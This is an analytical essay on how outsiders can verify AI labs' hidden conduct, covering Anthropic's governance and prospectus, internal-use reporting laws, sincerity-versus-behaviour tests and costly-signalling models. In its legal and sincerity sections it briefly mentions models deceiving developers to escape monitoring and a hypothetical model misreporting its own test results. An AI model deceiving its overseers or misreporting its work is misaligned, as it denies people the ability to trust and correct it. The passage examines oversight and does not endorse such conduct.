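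AI Lab Watch thought this omission made the Trust impossible to assess. If Amazon and Google held enough shares, a few investors might be able to abolish the Trust, and trustees who knew that might never use their powers. AI Lab Watch also suspected that the terms were weak, since Anthropic would have lost little by publishing strong ones. A commenter suggested instead that strong terms might have worried investors who had just seen OpenAI's board fire its chief executive. But the commenter also expected the major investors to know the details already, which makes this a poor reason for keeping them from the public.

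Delaware companies must file a certificate of incorporation, which anyone can obtain. It is unusually good evidence of the powers it describes because it also creates them. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the company's certificate as it stood that October. The Trust elected four of the seven directors, and Anthropic had to notify it before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Nothing in the certificate let shareholders override the Trust, so any power to dissolve the Trust had to be in its own agreement, which was unpublished. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have restricted the trustees' choice of directors.

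The certificate was also worth reading alongside Anthropic's announcements. When Vas Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now formed a majority. One of them resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not replaced him by 7 October. Its appointees then held three of the six occupied seats, and under the certificate the chief executive broke ties.

### What the prospectus revealed

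A company that sells shares to the American public must first publish a prospectus, and it can be sued if the document is materially false or misleading. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on 19 November. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing that contains the prospectus, states that the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. It also states that the seven founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

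The Trust's majority is weaker than the cover suggests. It elects three directors outright. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, it also nominates a seventh, who may hold the deciding vote, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. So in a dispute between the Trust and the founders, the deciding vote could belong to someone both sides had accepted.

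The public also learned how the Trust can end. In June 2026, Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate Anthropic's arrangement. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that, under the terms for the listed company, dissolving the Trust requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. This largely answers AI Lab Watch's fear about big investors, because Google and Amazon receive shares without ordinary votes, according to thezvi, and any one founder can block the Trust's dissolution.

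The remaining danger to the Trust comes from inside the company. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over delaying a model, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights". The founders may never want to do this, but the Trust is a weaker check on them than on outside investors, and they run the company. The new terms also don't show how secure the Trust was between 2023 and 2026, when different terms applied.

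A prospectus describes who has the authority to make decisions but gives much less detail about the decisions they made. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the committee has ever delayed a launch. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society, so even a full set of minutes might not show whether the board had kept to the mission.

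Delaware law lets shareholders inspect board records, including minutes, if they have a proper purpose such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, but the company can demand confidentiality. An outsider who buys a share of Anthropic may therefore be able to see the evidence, but without a right to publish it.

Other labs' structures are visible to different degrees. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose filings describe Alphabet's board but not how DeepMind decides to hold back a model. OpenAI agreed terms for its new structure with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. A critic quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change those terms because its structure was hindering a share sale.

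### Which laws reach inside

Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts, some passed and some only proposed. In most of them, "deploy" could cover more than public release, and some explicitly mentioned internal use. Wording that could cover internal use doesn't amount to an enforced duty, but several laws now require labs to report on what happens inside them.

California's SB 53 is the most explicit about internal use. It applies its strictest rules to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A risk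 counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, so a lab may do things its customers would strongly object to without meeting this definition.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring outside a test, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It covers stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. So if a foreign intelligence service stole a lab's best model, the lab would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless it led to death or injury. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report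 a serious danger to the authorities.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, but the New York law gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The EU AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Signatories send their safety framework to the Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each model by the time they put it on the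 market. They have five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights, even if no one was hurt. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines.

The European rules also have a gap, because they apply to models that a company puts on the EU market. The Act's preamble excludes a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A lab that kept its strongest model for its own research might argue that it had no duties to the Commission for that model.

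### Telling a regulator and telling the public

Most of this information goes to officials who keep it confidential. California exempts the incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. From 2027 the emergency office will publish a yearly report that anonymises and combines the information. If the report gives a total of four reported incidents, readers won't know whether one lab had all four. Signatories to the European Code are expected to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

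Confidential reporting still has some value. A lab takes a bigger risk by hiding an embarrassing finding from an authority that can penalise it than by hiding it from the public. Officials can also compare companies and ask further questions. But if they mostly read what a company sends them, they are relying on the company's word, backed by a penalty for lying. And outsiders learn almost nothing about a lab from the fact that it files reports, as with a pledge that every lab signs.

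Confidential filings to a regulator can later become public, as they do under securities law. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the filing became public 21 weeks later. American rules require a company to publish the filing before it markets the shares, because buyers need the information. SB 53, by contrast, sets no date for making a lab's internal-use summaries public. A regulator's review is also not an endorsement, and the prospectus carries a standard warning that the Commission has not ruled on its accuracy or adequacy.

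| Hidden condition | Who can see it today, and by what right | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Careful internal use of models | Staff, through their jobs; California's emergency office, which receives risk summaries under SB 53 | The lab's published framework; from 2027, combined and anonymised state reports |
| Not advancing the frontier with unreleased models | Staff; evaluators, by contract; the European Commission, for models covered by the AI Act | Remarks, leaks, estimates of computing power, and whatever evaluators may publish |
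| Strong security | Security staff; auditors, by contract; the EU's AI Office after a serious breach; California only if a theft causes death or injury | General descriptions of the defences |
| Stopping when risks are too high | Directors and executives, through their office; shareholders with a proper purpose, under company law | Written stopping conditions; committee names where the company discloses them |
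| An independent board | Directors; at Anthropic also the trustees, under the Trust's terms | Formal powers, from charters and prospectuses; rarely how anyone used them |
| Sharing safety research, including unwelcome results | Researchers and managers, through their jobs; evaluators, by contract | What the lab chooses to publish |

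## Should outsiders test sincerity, or only behaviour?

People who agree on how little outsiders can see of a lab still disagree about how to judge it. Some would judge it only by actions that someone can check. Others think outsiders must also decide whether the lab is sincere, because its motives will shape what it does in private. Still others would give a lab no credit for anything it hasn't proved.

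### The case for judging only behaviour

Outsiders can only infer a lab's motives from its actions, so judging its sincerity adds guesswork to evidence they already have. That judgement can also go out of date, because a lab can replace its chief executive or bring in investors with other priorities. And a bad motive does no harm until somebody acts on it. Model weights are as safe at a lab that guards them only to avoid losing money as at one that guards them equally well out of concern for humanity.

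A company also has no single set of motives for outsiders to test, because executives, directors, staff and investors all influence what it does and want different things.

On this view, outsiders should set standards, check whether each lab meets them and penalise the labs that don't. The standards are the same whether or not a lab has an inspiring founding story. California's SB 53 largely works this way, since it holds the largest developers to their published frameworks whatever their motives. Supporters don't have to claim that outsiders can see everything today. They would try to expose hidden acts through logs, inspections and whistleblower protection rather than speculate about the character of the people involved.

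### The case for judging sincerity too

No list of rules covers every choice a lab will face. Suppose staff find that a new model, used only inside the lab so far, misreported its own test results in four of 10,000 tasks. This could be a harmless quirk of training or the first sign of a scheming model. The lab could stop using the model for a month and investigate, retrain it until the four cases disappear, or carry on. A rule written two years earlier is unlikely to cover this case. Even if one did, applying it would depend on staff describing the finding fairly, and outsiders might never hear about the finding.

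Outsiders probably won't be able to check many of the decisive choices, because a lab is likely to first see dangerous behaviour in models it hasn't released. Outsiders therefore need some idea of how the lab acts when nobody can check.

*Political Representation* (2006), a philosophy blog post, gives three other examples of this kind of judgement: granting academics tenure, appointing judges for life and hiring a nanny. In each case, people concentrate on choosing the right person at the start. Parents can't write a rule for every hour of a nanny's day, so they look for someone who wants what they want for the child.

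### The case for putting the burden of proof on the lab

Supporters of the burden-of-proof position argue that if outsiders can't verify a condition, they should count it as unmet. A lab chose to build a technology it describes as dangerous and chose which evidence to withhold, while everyone else shares the risk without having agreed to it. Similarly, a drug company can't sell a new medicine merely because nobody has proved it harmful.

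Treating a condition as unmet is a rule for making decisions, and doesn't require believing that it is unmet. A regulator can refuse to license an untested drug without thinking it is poison. Likewise, an outsider can think that a lab's security is probably good and still give the lab no credit for it when deciding whether to work there or support stricter laws.

Silence can also be evidence. Suppose experts would grade the security of three labs at 9, 5 and 1 out of 10, and each lab could prove its grade at no cost. The best lab publishes its grade, because otherwise observers couldn't tell it from the others. Observers then know that a silent lab has either a 5 or a 1, so they expect a 3 on average. The middle lab therefore does better by publishing its 5. Only the worst lab stays silent, so observers can infer that its grade is 1.

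### Selecting good types or sanctioning poor performance

Voters face a similar choice between judging character and judging conduct. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, Fearon (2012, first published in 1999) defines one party as accountable to another if it is obliged to act on the other's behalf and the other can punish or reward it for how it does so. In this sense, chief executives are accountable to their boards, and elected politicians to voters.

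Voters can use elections to punish poor performance. If they reliably vote out politicians who govern badly, even a selfish politician has a reason to govern well. Voters can also use elections to select candidates who share their goals and would behave well without the threat of being voted out.

Using past conduct to decide whom to punish can conflict with using it to decide whom to trust. If a voter chooses whoever will govern better in future, she may keep a poor performer who still looks better than the challenger, and politicians will learn that they can get away with poor performance. The conflict disappears if politicians differ only in whether they behave well without supervision, because bad conduct then also shows who can't be trusted unsupervised. Sincere and strategic labs differ in this way. If a lab deliberately breaks a safety commitment because it thinks nobody will notice,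 outsiders have reason both to punish it and to distrust it later.

Fearon thinks selection explains elections better when voters can barely observe what politicians do or tell whether it serves the public, and when candidates differ in ways that voters can at least partly detect. The first condition holds for much of what labs do internally, which outsiders can barely observe or judge. The second is much less certain, and the sincerity position depends on it, because careful selection achieves nothing if all labs would behave the same way in private or if outsiders can't tell them apart.

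Mansbridge (2008), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, argues that selection works well when agents face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor and have to act flexibly. These conditions closely match those of a lab working on unreleased models. She pairs selection with a form of accountability in which agents explain their decisions to the people they serve and discuss them together, instead of facing monitoring and penalties. For a lab, this could mean publishing its reasons for a major decision. Those reasons would be useful to outsiders but wouldn't establish sincerity, since a strategic lab can also write good ones.

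The comparison with elections is limited because the public can't vote a lab out. Regulators can sanction labs by fining them, while job applicants, investors and donors select among them. So the right test depends partly on who is applying it. A regulator should not fine a company for seeming insincere, but an engineer who is about to spend ten years at a lab can hardly avoid judging the people who run it.

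Sanctions can also distort what officials do. *The Politician and the Judge*, by Maskin and Tirole, compares officials who face re-election with officials who don't. Re-election lets the public screen and discipline officials, but it can also make them pander to public opinion and neglect the welfare of minorities. Similarly, a lab under public scrutiny might focus on stopping its model from telling offensive jokes, which the public easily notices, and neglect research on whether the model deceives its makers.

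### What passing a test reveals

Sanctions can work well and still give outsiders very little evidence about whether a lab is sincere or strategic. Suppose sincere labs always pass a test they know about, and strategic labs pass it 95% of the time because failure would be embarrassing. Of 100 sincere and 100 strategic labs, 195 would pass, and 100 of those would be sincere. By the odds method in the first section, an observer who was 50% confident that a lab was sincere should be 51% confident after it passes.

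More tests help only if strategic labs that pass one might fail another. Suppose an observer is initially 50% confident that a lab is sincere, sincere labs always pass, and 95% of strategic labs pass each test. If the tests are independent, 60% of strategic labs pass ten in a row, and a lab that passes all ten is 63% likely to be sincere. But if the same 95% of strategic labs pass every time, ten passes are no better evidence than one. A test that the lab doesn't know about is far more informative. If only 20% of strategic labs pass it, a single pass raises the observer's confidence from 50% to 83%.

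Supporters of judging only behaviour can reasonably reply that the announced test did what they wanted, since almost every lab passed. The result is weak evidence about motives because the labs had a strong incentive to comply. The more a lab gains from a good reputation, the better it behaves in public and the less outsiders can learn about it from that behaviour.

Testing only behaviour doesn't cover choices outsiders can't see. Suppose sincere labs always keep their hidden commitments, while strategic labs keep theirs only 20% of the time. An observer who thinks a lab is equally likely to be either should expect it to keep a hidden commitment 60% of the time before an announced test, and 61% after it passes. Someone who mistakes good behaviour for sincerity may relax supervision after a run of passes, and strategic labs would then start to behave differently.

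Failing a test can be more informative than passing it. A single failure would expose a strategic lab only if sincere labs never failed, but sincere labs make mistakes. If 3% of sincere labs fail by accident and 5% of strategic labs fail, a failure lowers confidence in a lab's sincerity from 50% to 38%, which is a reason to ask further questions but not proof of bad faith.

### Deceit or a change of mind

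In November 2025 a critic published a post arguing that Anthropic would remain untrustworthy unless its governance changed. The post listed cases where the company seemed to act contrary to what its leaders had said, including their private assurances about not pushing the frontier. Commenters argued about what such cases can prove.

One commenter, who disclosed that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares, agreed that the evidence was worth collecting but objected to the post's conclusion. He wrote that lab leaders sometimes have to change their minds, and that the post didn't address how much of the gap between words and actions came from that and how much from deceit. He also found "untrustworthy" too vague, since it could mean less trustworthy than other AI companies, than companies in general, or than some stated standard. He thought outsiders underestimate how much lab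 leaders have to handle at once and how easily a broadly trustworthy leader can get some of it wrong.

The critic replied that a plain verdict can be accurate even when the details are complicated. According to the post, readers should consider what sort of company would produce all of the cases taken together. It also argues that if Anthropic's leaders were simply learning, their views would have moved in various directions, but that they kept moving towards a less careful company.

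Other commenters thought the dispute over intent missed the point. One wrote that Anthropic had made explicit statements and then gone against them, and that people needed to know whether it would keep future commitments when it had a reason not to. An OpenAI employee defended both companies, arguing that the field had changed, that the leaders of every AI company had revised their views, and that this made sense while everyone was still learning.

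Another commenter suggested an explanation between deceit and an honest change of mind. Anthropic's leaders might sincerely pursue the mission but have biased judgement about it, report events selectively without feeling dishonest, or overlook things as people in large organisations do. The commenter thought a coordinated deception of the staff was extremely implausible, partly because Anthropic employs many people of the sort who quit OpenAI in protest.

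A list of shifts in a lab's position doesn't prove that its leaders were deceitful. The reason for a broken promise may hardly matter to someone who only needs to know whether to rely on the next one, but it matters more to anyone trying to fix the problem. Leaders who often change their minds could make a commitment that they can't revise alone. Leaders who deceive themselves need people around them who can challenge their reasoning. Leaders who lie will look for ways around any new commitment, so outsiders would need to inspect the lab.

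### Evidence that would tell them apart

The critic's point about direction has some merit, because people who expect to find AI less dangerous next year should already think it less dangerous today. Honest learners therefore can't predict which way they will next change their minds. If a lab changed its mind six times for unrelated reasons, and each change was equally likely to help or hurt its business, the chance that all six would help is 1 in 64.

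However, a single cause, such as a rival catching up, could explain all six changes, in which case they count as one. A critic's list may also leave out changes that went the other way. And the argument applies to beliefs, not policies; a lab that is as worried as ever may still loosen its rules because competition has made them harder to keep.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, shows how hard such a case is to settle. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out capability levels, the safeguards each would require, and a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word.

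Holden Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, disagreed. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that he would have predicted fundamental changes from the start, because other big projects of his had changed almost beyond recognition. Critics replied that people had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards, not to remove the policy's central promise. Some of them had heard from employees that the policy was binding on the company. Karnofsky asked who specifically had promised what, and who had relied on it.

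The most useful evidence in that discussion dates from before the change. In an earlier report, Karnofsky suggested that labs include an escape clause letting them drop their commitments if a rival that ignored such commitments was close to building more capable models. This supports his claim that his view had been consistent. But one critic answered that he had read Anthropic's promise as unconditional, and that if it had always depended on rivals, Anthropic could have said so in the policy. The report also can't show what Anthropic's other leaders believed when they made the promise.

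Critics need dated evidence too. After the change, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI safety writer, asked people not to "always be surprised in the same direction" when his cynicism proved right. A commenter on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was willing to give him credit, but asked where he had said beforehand that the policy was empty.

The way a lab announces a change is also evidence. According to the November 2025 post, Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its tests for each danger level before training models at the level below. It removed the promise in October 2024 without mentioning this in its announcement, and later acknowledged the removal only in a list of changes inside the policy document. Carelessness could explain that. But a lab with good reasons for the change could easily have explained them, and readers could then have judged them.

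A change of mind can't explain some disputed statements. In 2025 Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, wrote that New York's RAISE Act posed a real risk to smaller companies. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, replied that it covered only companies spending more than $100 million on computing for the final training runs of frontier models. If Bores was right, Clark's claim was wrong when he made it. Clark might have misread the bill or misled his readers, and outsiders can't tell which from his post alone.

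| Evidence | Suggests deceit | Suggests a change of mind | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal records from when leaders made the promise | They already planned to drop it | They planned and budgeted to keep it | Insiders, or a court during a lawsuit |
| What leaders told different audiences at the same time | Contradictory accounts | The same account | Anyone, if the audiences compare notes |
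| How the lab announced the change | Silently, or with a misleading description | Prominently, with reasons | Anyone with the old and new versions |
| The reasons for the change | Facts the leaders already knew when they promised | New facts that would also persuade a neutral person | The public sees the stated reasons; insiders may know others |
| The direction of several unrelated changes | All helped the business | Some hurt the business | Anyone, for public changes |

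Internal records would usually be the best evidence of whether a lab is sincere, but outsiders rarely get them. The next best test is to compare what different audiences heard from the lab. If they heard conflicting accounts in the same week, a change of mind is unlikely to be the reason, but the audiences may have understood the same words differently.

### Where each position fails

A lab can follow a rule and still defeat its purpose. Google labelled Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", which left room to argue about whether the model had been deployed, and OpenAI could claim that ambiguous wording in its framework excused it from extra safeguards. Neither case proves bad faith. But if a lab decides for itself when a rule applies, it can avoid the rule by interpreting it in its own favour. A critic in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that Karnofsky himself described bad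 incentives of this kind in Anthropic's old policy, which forced the company to act once it declared that a model had crossed a danger threshold. Stricter wording would close some loopholes but not unforeseen ones.

A sincere lab can still be wrong. Another commenter on the November 2025 post thought Anthropic's leaders were much less worried than he was about models turning against their makers. He expected that, if the evidence were ambiguous, they would be more willing than he was to build something more powerful, however honest they were. An outsider who shares his view of the danger would gain little from proof of their sincerity. Sincere people may even be harder to stop, because they believe their reasons. The sincerity test must therefore also cover a lab's competence and its beliefs about risk. Outsiders can at least examine the beliefs it publishes.

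The burden-of-proof position fails when no lab could meet the burden. As the first section explained, a lab can't easily prove that it has no dangerous undisclosed model. If every lab fails whatever it does, the verdict gives none of them a reason to improve and doesn't help an engineer choose the more careful one, though it may justify stricter rules for the whole industry.

Silence is also harder to interpret when disclosure harms the lab. Suppose each of the three labs in the earlier example would lose three points by publishing its security grade, because the details would help thieves. The best lab still publishes, since its net score of 6 is higher than anything it could get by staying silent. The middle lab would get a 2 by publishing, but observers will expect a 3 if it stays silent. It therefore stays silent, as does the worst lab, and anyone who treats silence as proof of bad security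 will be wrong about one of the two.

The position is much stronger for evidence that a lab could release with little harm. Anthropic, for instance, could have published the size of the shareholder majority needed to change its Trust without helping anyone steal a model. When a lab withholds such evidence, outsiders can reasonably count the condition as unmet until the lab gives a good reason.

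## The case for costly signals

A lab that can't prove it meets a hidden condition may still be able to send a costly signal, which is an act that a strategic lab would lose too much by copying. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage argues that many parties would gain if AI developers could show convincingly that they aren't a danger to others. The developers want people to trust them, and their rivals want to know that they are taking precautions, because then nobody has to skip precautions to keep up.

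### Cheap talk and Spence's model

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make. Cheap talk is informative when both sides want the same thing. For example, a driver who signals left has no reason to mislead the driver behind. But a strategic lab gains from appearing sincere, so both strategic and sincere labs will say they put safety first, and outsiders learn almost nothing from the claim.

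Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market describes a way around this. Employers can't see which applicants are productive, and every applicant claims to be. Suppose productive people find it easier to get a degree. The degree can then be hard enough that a graduate's wage makes studying worthwhile only for them. Employers can sensibly pay graduates more, even if students learn nothing useful at university. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, quotes Spence's assumption that education adds nothing to productivity.

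A signal separates sincere labs from strategic ones if it costs a strategic lab more than it would gain from being believed, and costs a sincere lab less than it would gain. If either condition fails, the labs pool, meaning that they all send the signal or none of them does. An act can therefore be very expensive and reveal nothing about motives. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a signal can also be convincing and cost an honest sender nothing, because only the cost to a dishonest sender makes it credible.

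### How long a delay has to be

Suppose a lab can show caution by waiting to release a finished model, and outsiders can see how long it waits. Being believed is worth 100 to a sincere lab and to a strategic one, in recruits, customers and goodwill from regulators. Each month of delay costs either lab 20 in lost sales. The sincere lab uses each month to find and fix dangers, which it values at 10, so its net loss is 10 a month. The strategic lab doesn't care about the dangers, so it loses the full 20.

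If outsiders trust any lab that waits four months, a strategic lab will pay 80 to gain 100, so the delay proves nothing. If they insist on six months, it would have to pay 120 and won't bother, while a sincere lab pays 60 and still gains 40. If they insist on eleven months, even a sincere lab would lose by waiting. Only delays of 5 to 10 months separate the two. (At exactly five months the strategic lab breaks even, and at exactly ten the sincere lab does.)

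The shortest delay that works is the value of being believed to a strategic lab divided by its monthly cost. The longest is the same calculation for a sincere lab. Small changes in the assumptions can close the gap between them:

| Case | Value of being believed (strategic / sincere) | Monthly cost (strategic / sincere) | Strategic lab copies up to | Sincere lab waits up to | Delays that separate |
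|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 100 / 100 | 20 / 10 | 5 months | 10 months | 5 to 10 months |
| Delay brings no safety benefit | 100 / 100 | 20 / 20 | 5 months | 5 months | None |
| Trust becomes worth twice as much | 200 / 200 | 20 / 10 | 10 months | 20 months | 10 to 20 months |
| Strategic lab gains more from trust | 250 / 100 | 20 / 10 | 12.5 months | 10 months | None |

In the second case, a delay doesn't distinguish the labs because nobody studies the model while it sits on a server. Both labs lose 20 a month, so any delay long enough to deter the strategic lab also deters the sincere one. In the third case, trust has become more valuable, perhaps because the labs are about to sell shares or legislators are deciding whom to regulate. A five-month delay is no longer convincing, and a sincere lab must now lose at least 100 to set itself apart, twice as much as before.

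The last case may be the most worrying. Patell and Guest (2026) find the same problem among states in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which is about how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to destroy them. An aggressive state gains more than a peaceful one from being trusted, because trust gives it time to become dominant. A lab that planned to win exemption from inspections and then cut its safety budget might likewise give up more to be trusted than an honest lab would.

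Labs of the same type differ, so a signal usually shifts the odds that a lab is sincere without proving it. Suppose there are ten sincere labs and ten strategic ones, with the monthly costs of the starting example. Being believed is worth 100 to each lab, except for two strategic labs that are about to sell shares and value it at 200. A seven-month delay costs a strategic lab 140, so only those two strategic labs wait, along with all ten sincere ones. Of the 12 labs that waited, 10 are sincere, so an observer should be 83% confident that any one of them is sincere.

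Signalling can also leave sincere labs worse off than if no lab signalled. Suppose observers start out 80% confident in every lab, and that this trust is worth 80 to a lab. A sincere lab that waits five months to earn full trust ends up with 50. But once some labs are waiting, observers become suspicious of any lab that doesn't, so a sincere lab can't get back to 80 by not waiting.

### Four kinds of cost

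Quek sorts costly signals by whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether its size depends on what the sender does next. This gives four kinds. Sunk costs and tied hands come from a 1997 paper by James Fearon, and Quek added instalment costs and reducible costs.

| Kind of cost | When the lab pays | Does keeping its word change the cost? | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes. It pays only if it breaks its word | A lab signs a contract to give $500 million to charity if it ever releases a model before outsiders have tested it |
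| Sunk | Now | No | A lab gives a university $50 million for safety research |
| Instalment | Later | No | A lab agrees to pay an outside firm to monitor its training runs for ten years |
| Reducible | Now | Yes. It gets money back if it keeps its word | A lab deposits $500 million with a trustee, who returns it after five years if the lab has kept its security promises |

Agreeing to a penalty for breaking a promise costs a sincere lab nothing unless it breaks the promise by accident. Whether the penalty deters a strategic lab depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose breaking the promise would earn a lab $100 million, and the penalty is $500 million. If outsiders would notice every breach, no lab would break the promise. If they would notice only one breach in ten, the expected penalty is $50 million, and a strategic lab would sign the contract and break it. The contract in the table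 might work because a release is public. A similar contract about internal use would be much weaker because outsiders would be less likely to notice a breach.

A sunk cost, such as a $50 million gift, is the same for a strategic lab as for a sincere one, so it distinguishes them only if the sincere lab values the research itself or gains more from being believed. Instalment costs have the same problem, and the lab might also stop paying. Quek suggests that a sender may need to back up instalments by tying its hands, for example with a heavy penalty for cancelling the monitoring contract early.

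A lab pays a reducible cost up front, so nobody has to collect the money after a breach. Patell and Guest count this among the more promising kinds of signal for states because it doesn't rely on an angry public to punish a broken promise, though they admit that such deposits have little precedent. A lab can create a reducible cost without a trustee by paying early for something it would need anyway to keep its promise. Quek gives the example of a country that builds bomb shelters before a war. The shelters reduce the harm it would suffer from fighting, so its threat to fight becomes more believable. Similarly, a lab could make a promise to keep its model weights in a highly secure data centre more believable by building the data centre first.

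Quek tested how people react to the four kinds of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z over territory, and that X's signal carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
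|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made the threat more believable only when X could get the money back. For the other three kinds of signal, a cheap one worked no better than a free one. Fearon had suggested this could happen because a half-hearted signal shows the sender wasn't willing to pay for a bigger one. A high cost made the threat clearly more believable for every kind except instalments, where the gain over a free signal was small enough to be due to chance.

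The participants judged threats between imaginary countries, so the scores can't predict how regulators or engineers would react to a lab. The scores also measure only what people believe, not whether they are right to believe it. Still, they give a lab some reason to doubt that a token sacrifice will convince anyone.

### Why reassurance costs honest labs too

States use threats to convince rivals that they will fight, and reassurance to convince them that they mean no harm. A safety-motivated lab is usually trying to reassure. Yoder, who builds on and partly disagrees with the political scientist Andrew Kydd, argues that reassurance is harder than making threats. Kydd sees reassurance as a way for states to avoid conflicts of interest before they arise.

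A leader who publicly vows to defend a territory, and means it, can make that threat without penalty, because voters would punish only backing down. Honest reassurance, however, usually requires a sacrifice. A state can show peaceful intentions by shrinking its army, but that leaves it weaker against every other country, including those that have promised it nothing. Kydd suggested that leaders could commit themselves to peace by publicly supporting a pacifist ideology, but Yoder objects that the ideology would also restrain them against hostile third countries. Buying only defensive weapons has a similar drawback when offensive ones are more efficient, as Kydd accepts.

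A lab that holds back its best model loses customers and perhaps researchers to its rivals, some of which may be more reckless. A sincere lab may therefore have good reason to wait one month instead of six. But a strategic lab, which only wants to look sincere, can also wait a month. When sincere labs find strong signals too damaging to send, outsiders can't distinguish them from strategic labs that copy their weak ones.

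Public promises also bind a sender less when they are meant to reassure than when they are meant to threaten. Yoder cites experiments in which voters punished leaders less for breaking an assurance to a foreign rival than for abandoning a threat, or didn't punish them at all. Investors and customers might be just as forgiving of a lab that promised to wait and then released a very good model early. Employees who joined because of the promise are more likely to object.

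Outsiders also have trouble judging a sender's intentions while it is growing more powerful. In the early 2000s, American observers struggled to interpret China's cooperative behaviour because China had good reason to cooperate whatever it planned to do later. Provoking the United States would have put its rise at risk. A young lab that needs safety-minded recruits and friendly regulators likewise has good reason to behave well, so outsiders can learn little from its behaviour about what it will do once it leads the field and needs those recruits and regulators less.

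Patell and Guest add that powerful AI could make its owner so rich that today's penalties would look trivial, and that leaders' intentions can change once they get used to power. A signal that was accurate when the lab sent it can therefore mislead people who rely on it five years later.

Outsiders may also misjudge why a lab cooperated. A lab might delay a model out of caution, because it is short of chips, or because the model keeps making embarrassing mistakes. If a strategic lab has no spare chips to serve customers, it gives up nothing by waiting, so no delay is long enough to show that a lab is sincere.

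Yoder doesn't rule out reassurance, and one remedy he discusses also applies well to labs. A state can take some precautions against every rising power, however friendly it seems, which leaves a rising power less to gain by pretending. Similarly, if regulators inspected every lab, including the trusted ones, a lab would gain less from being believed. Suppose that in the starting example this gain falls from 100 to 60. The shortest delay that separates the labs then falls from five months to three. Inspections could therefore make voluntary signals less burdensome for sincere labs, as well as catching some breaches directly.

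### *Decoding Intentions* and OpenAI's board

The best-known application of this theory to AI companies is *Decoding Intentions*, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, published in October 2023. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was then a director of OpenAI, wrote it mainly for policymakers, who need to judge the intentions of both governments and companies. *Decoding Intentions* defines costly signals as statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it fails to follow through. This definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs less well, because the sender incurs sunk costs whether or not it follows through.

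The report illustrates Quek's four kinds of cost with examples from AI. A company can tie its hands by publicly committing to test its models. Building large testing facilities is a sunk cost, and continued verification of AI systems is an instalment cost. Investing in more interpretable models, whose workings people can understand, is a reducible cost. The report also lists licensing requirements as a sunk cost. They may show that a government is serious, but a licence that every developer must hold can't show which developers are sincere.

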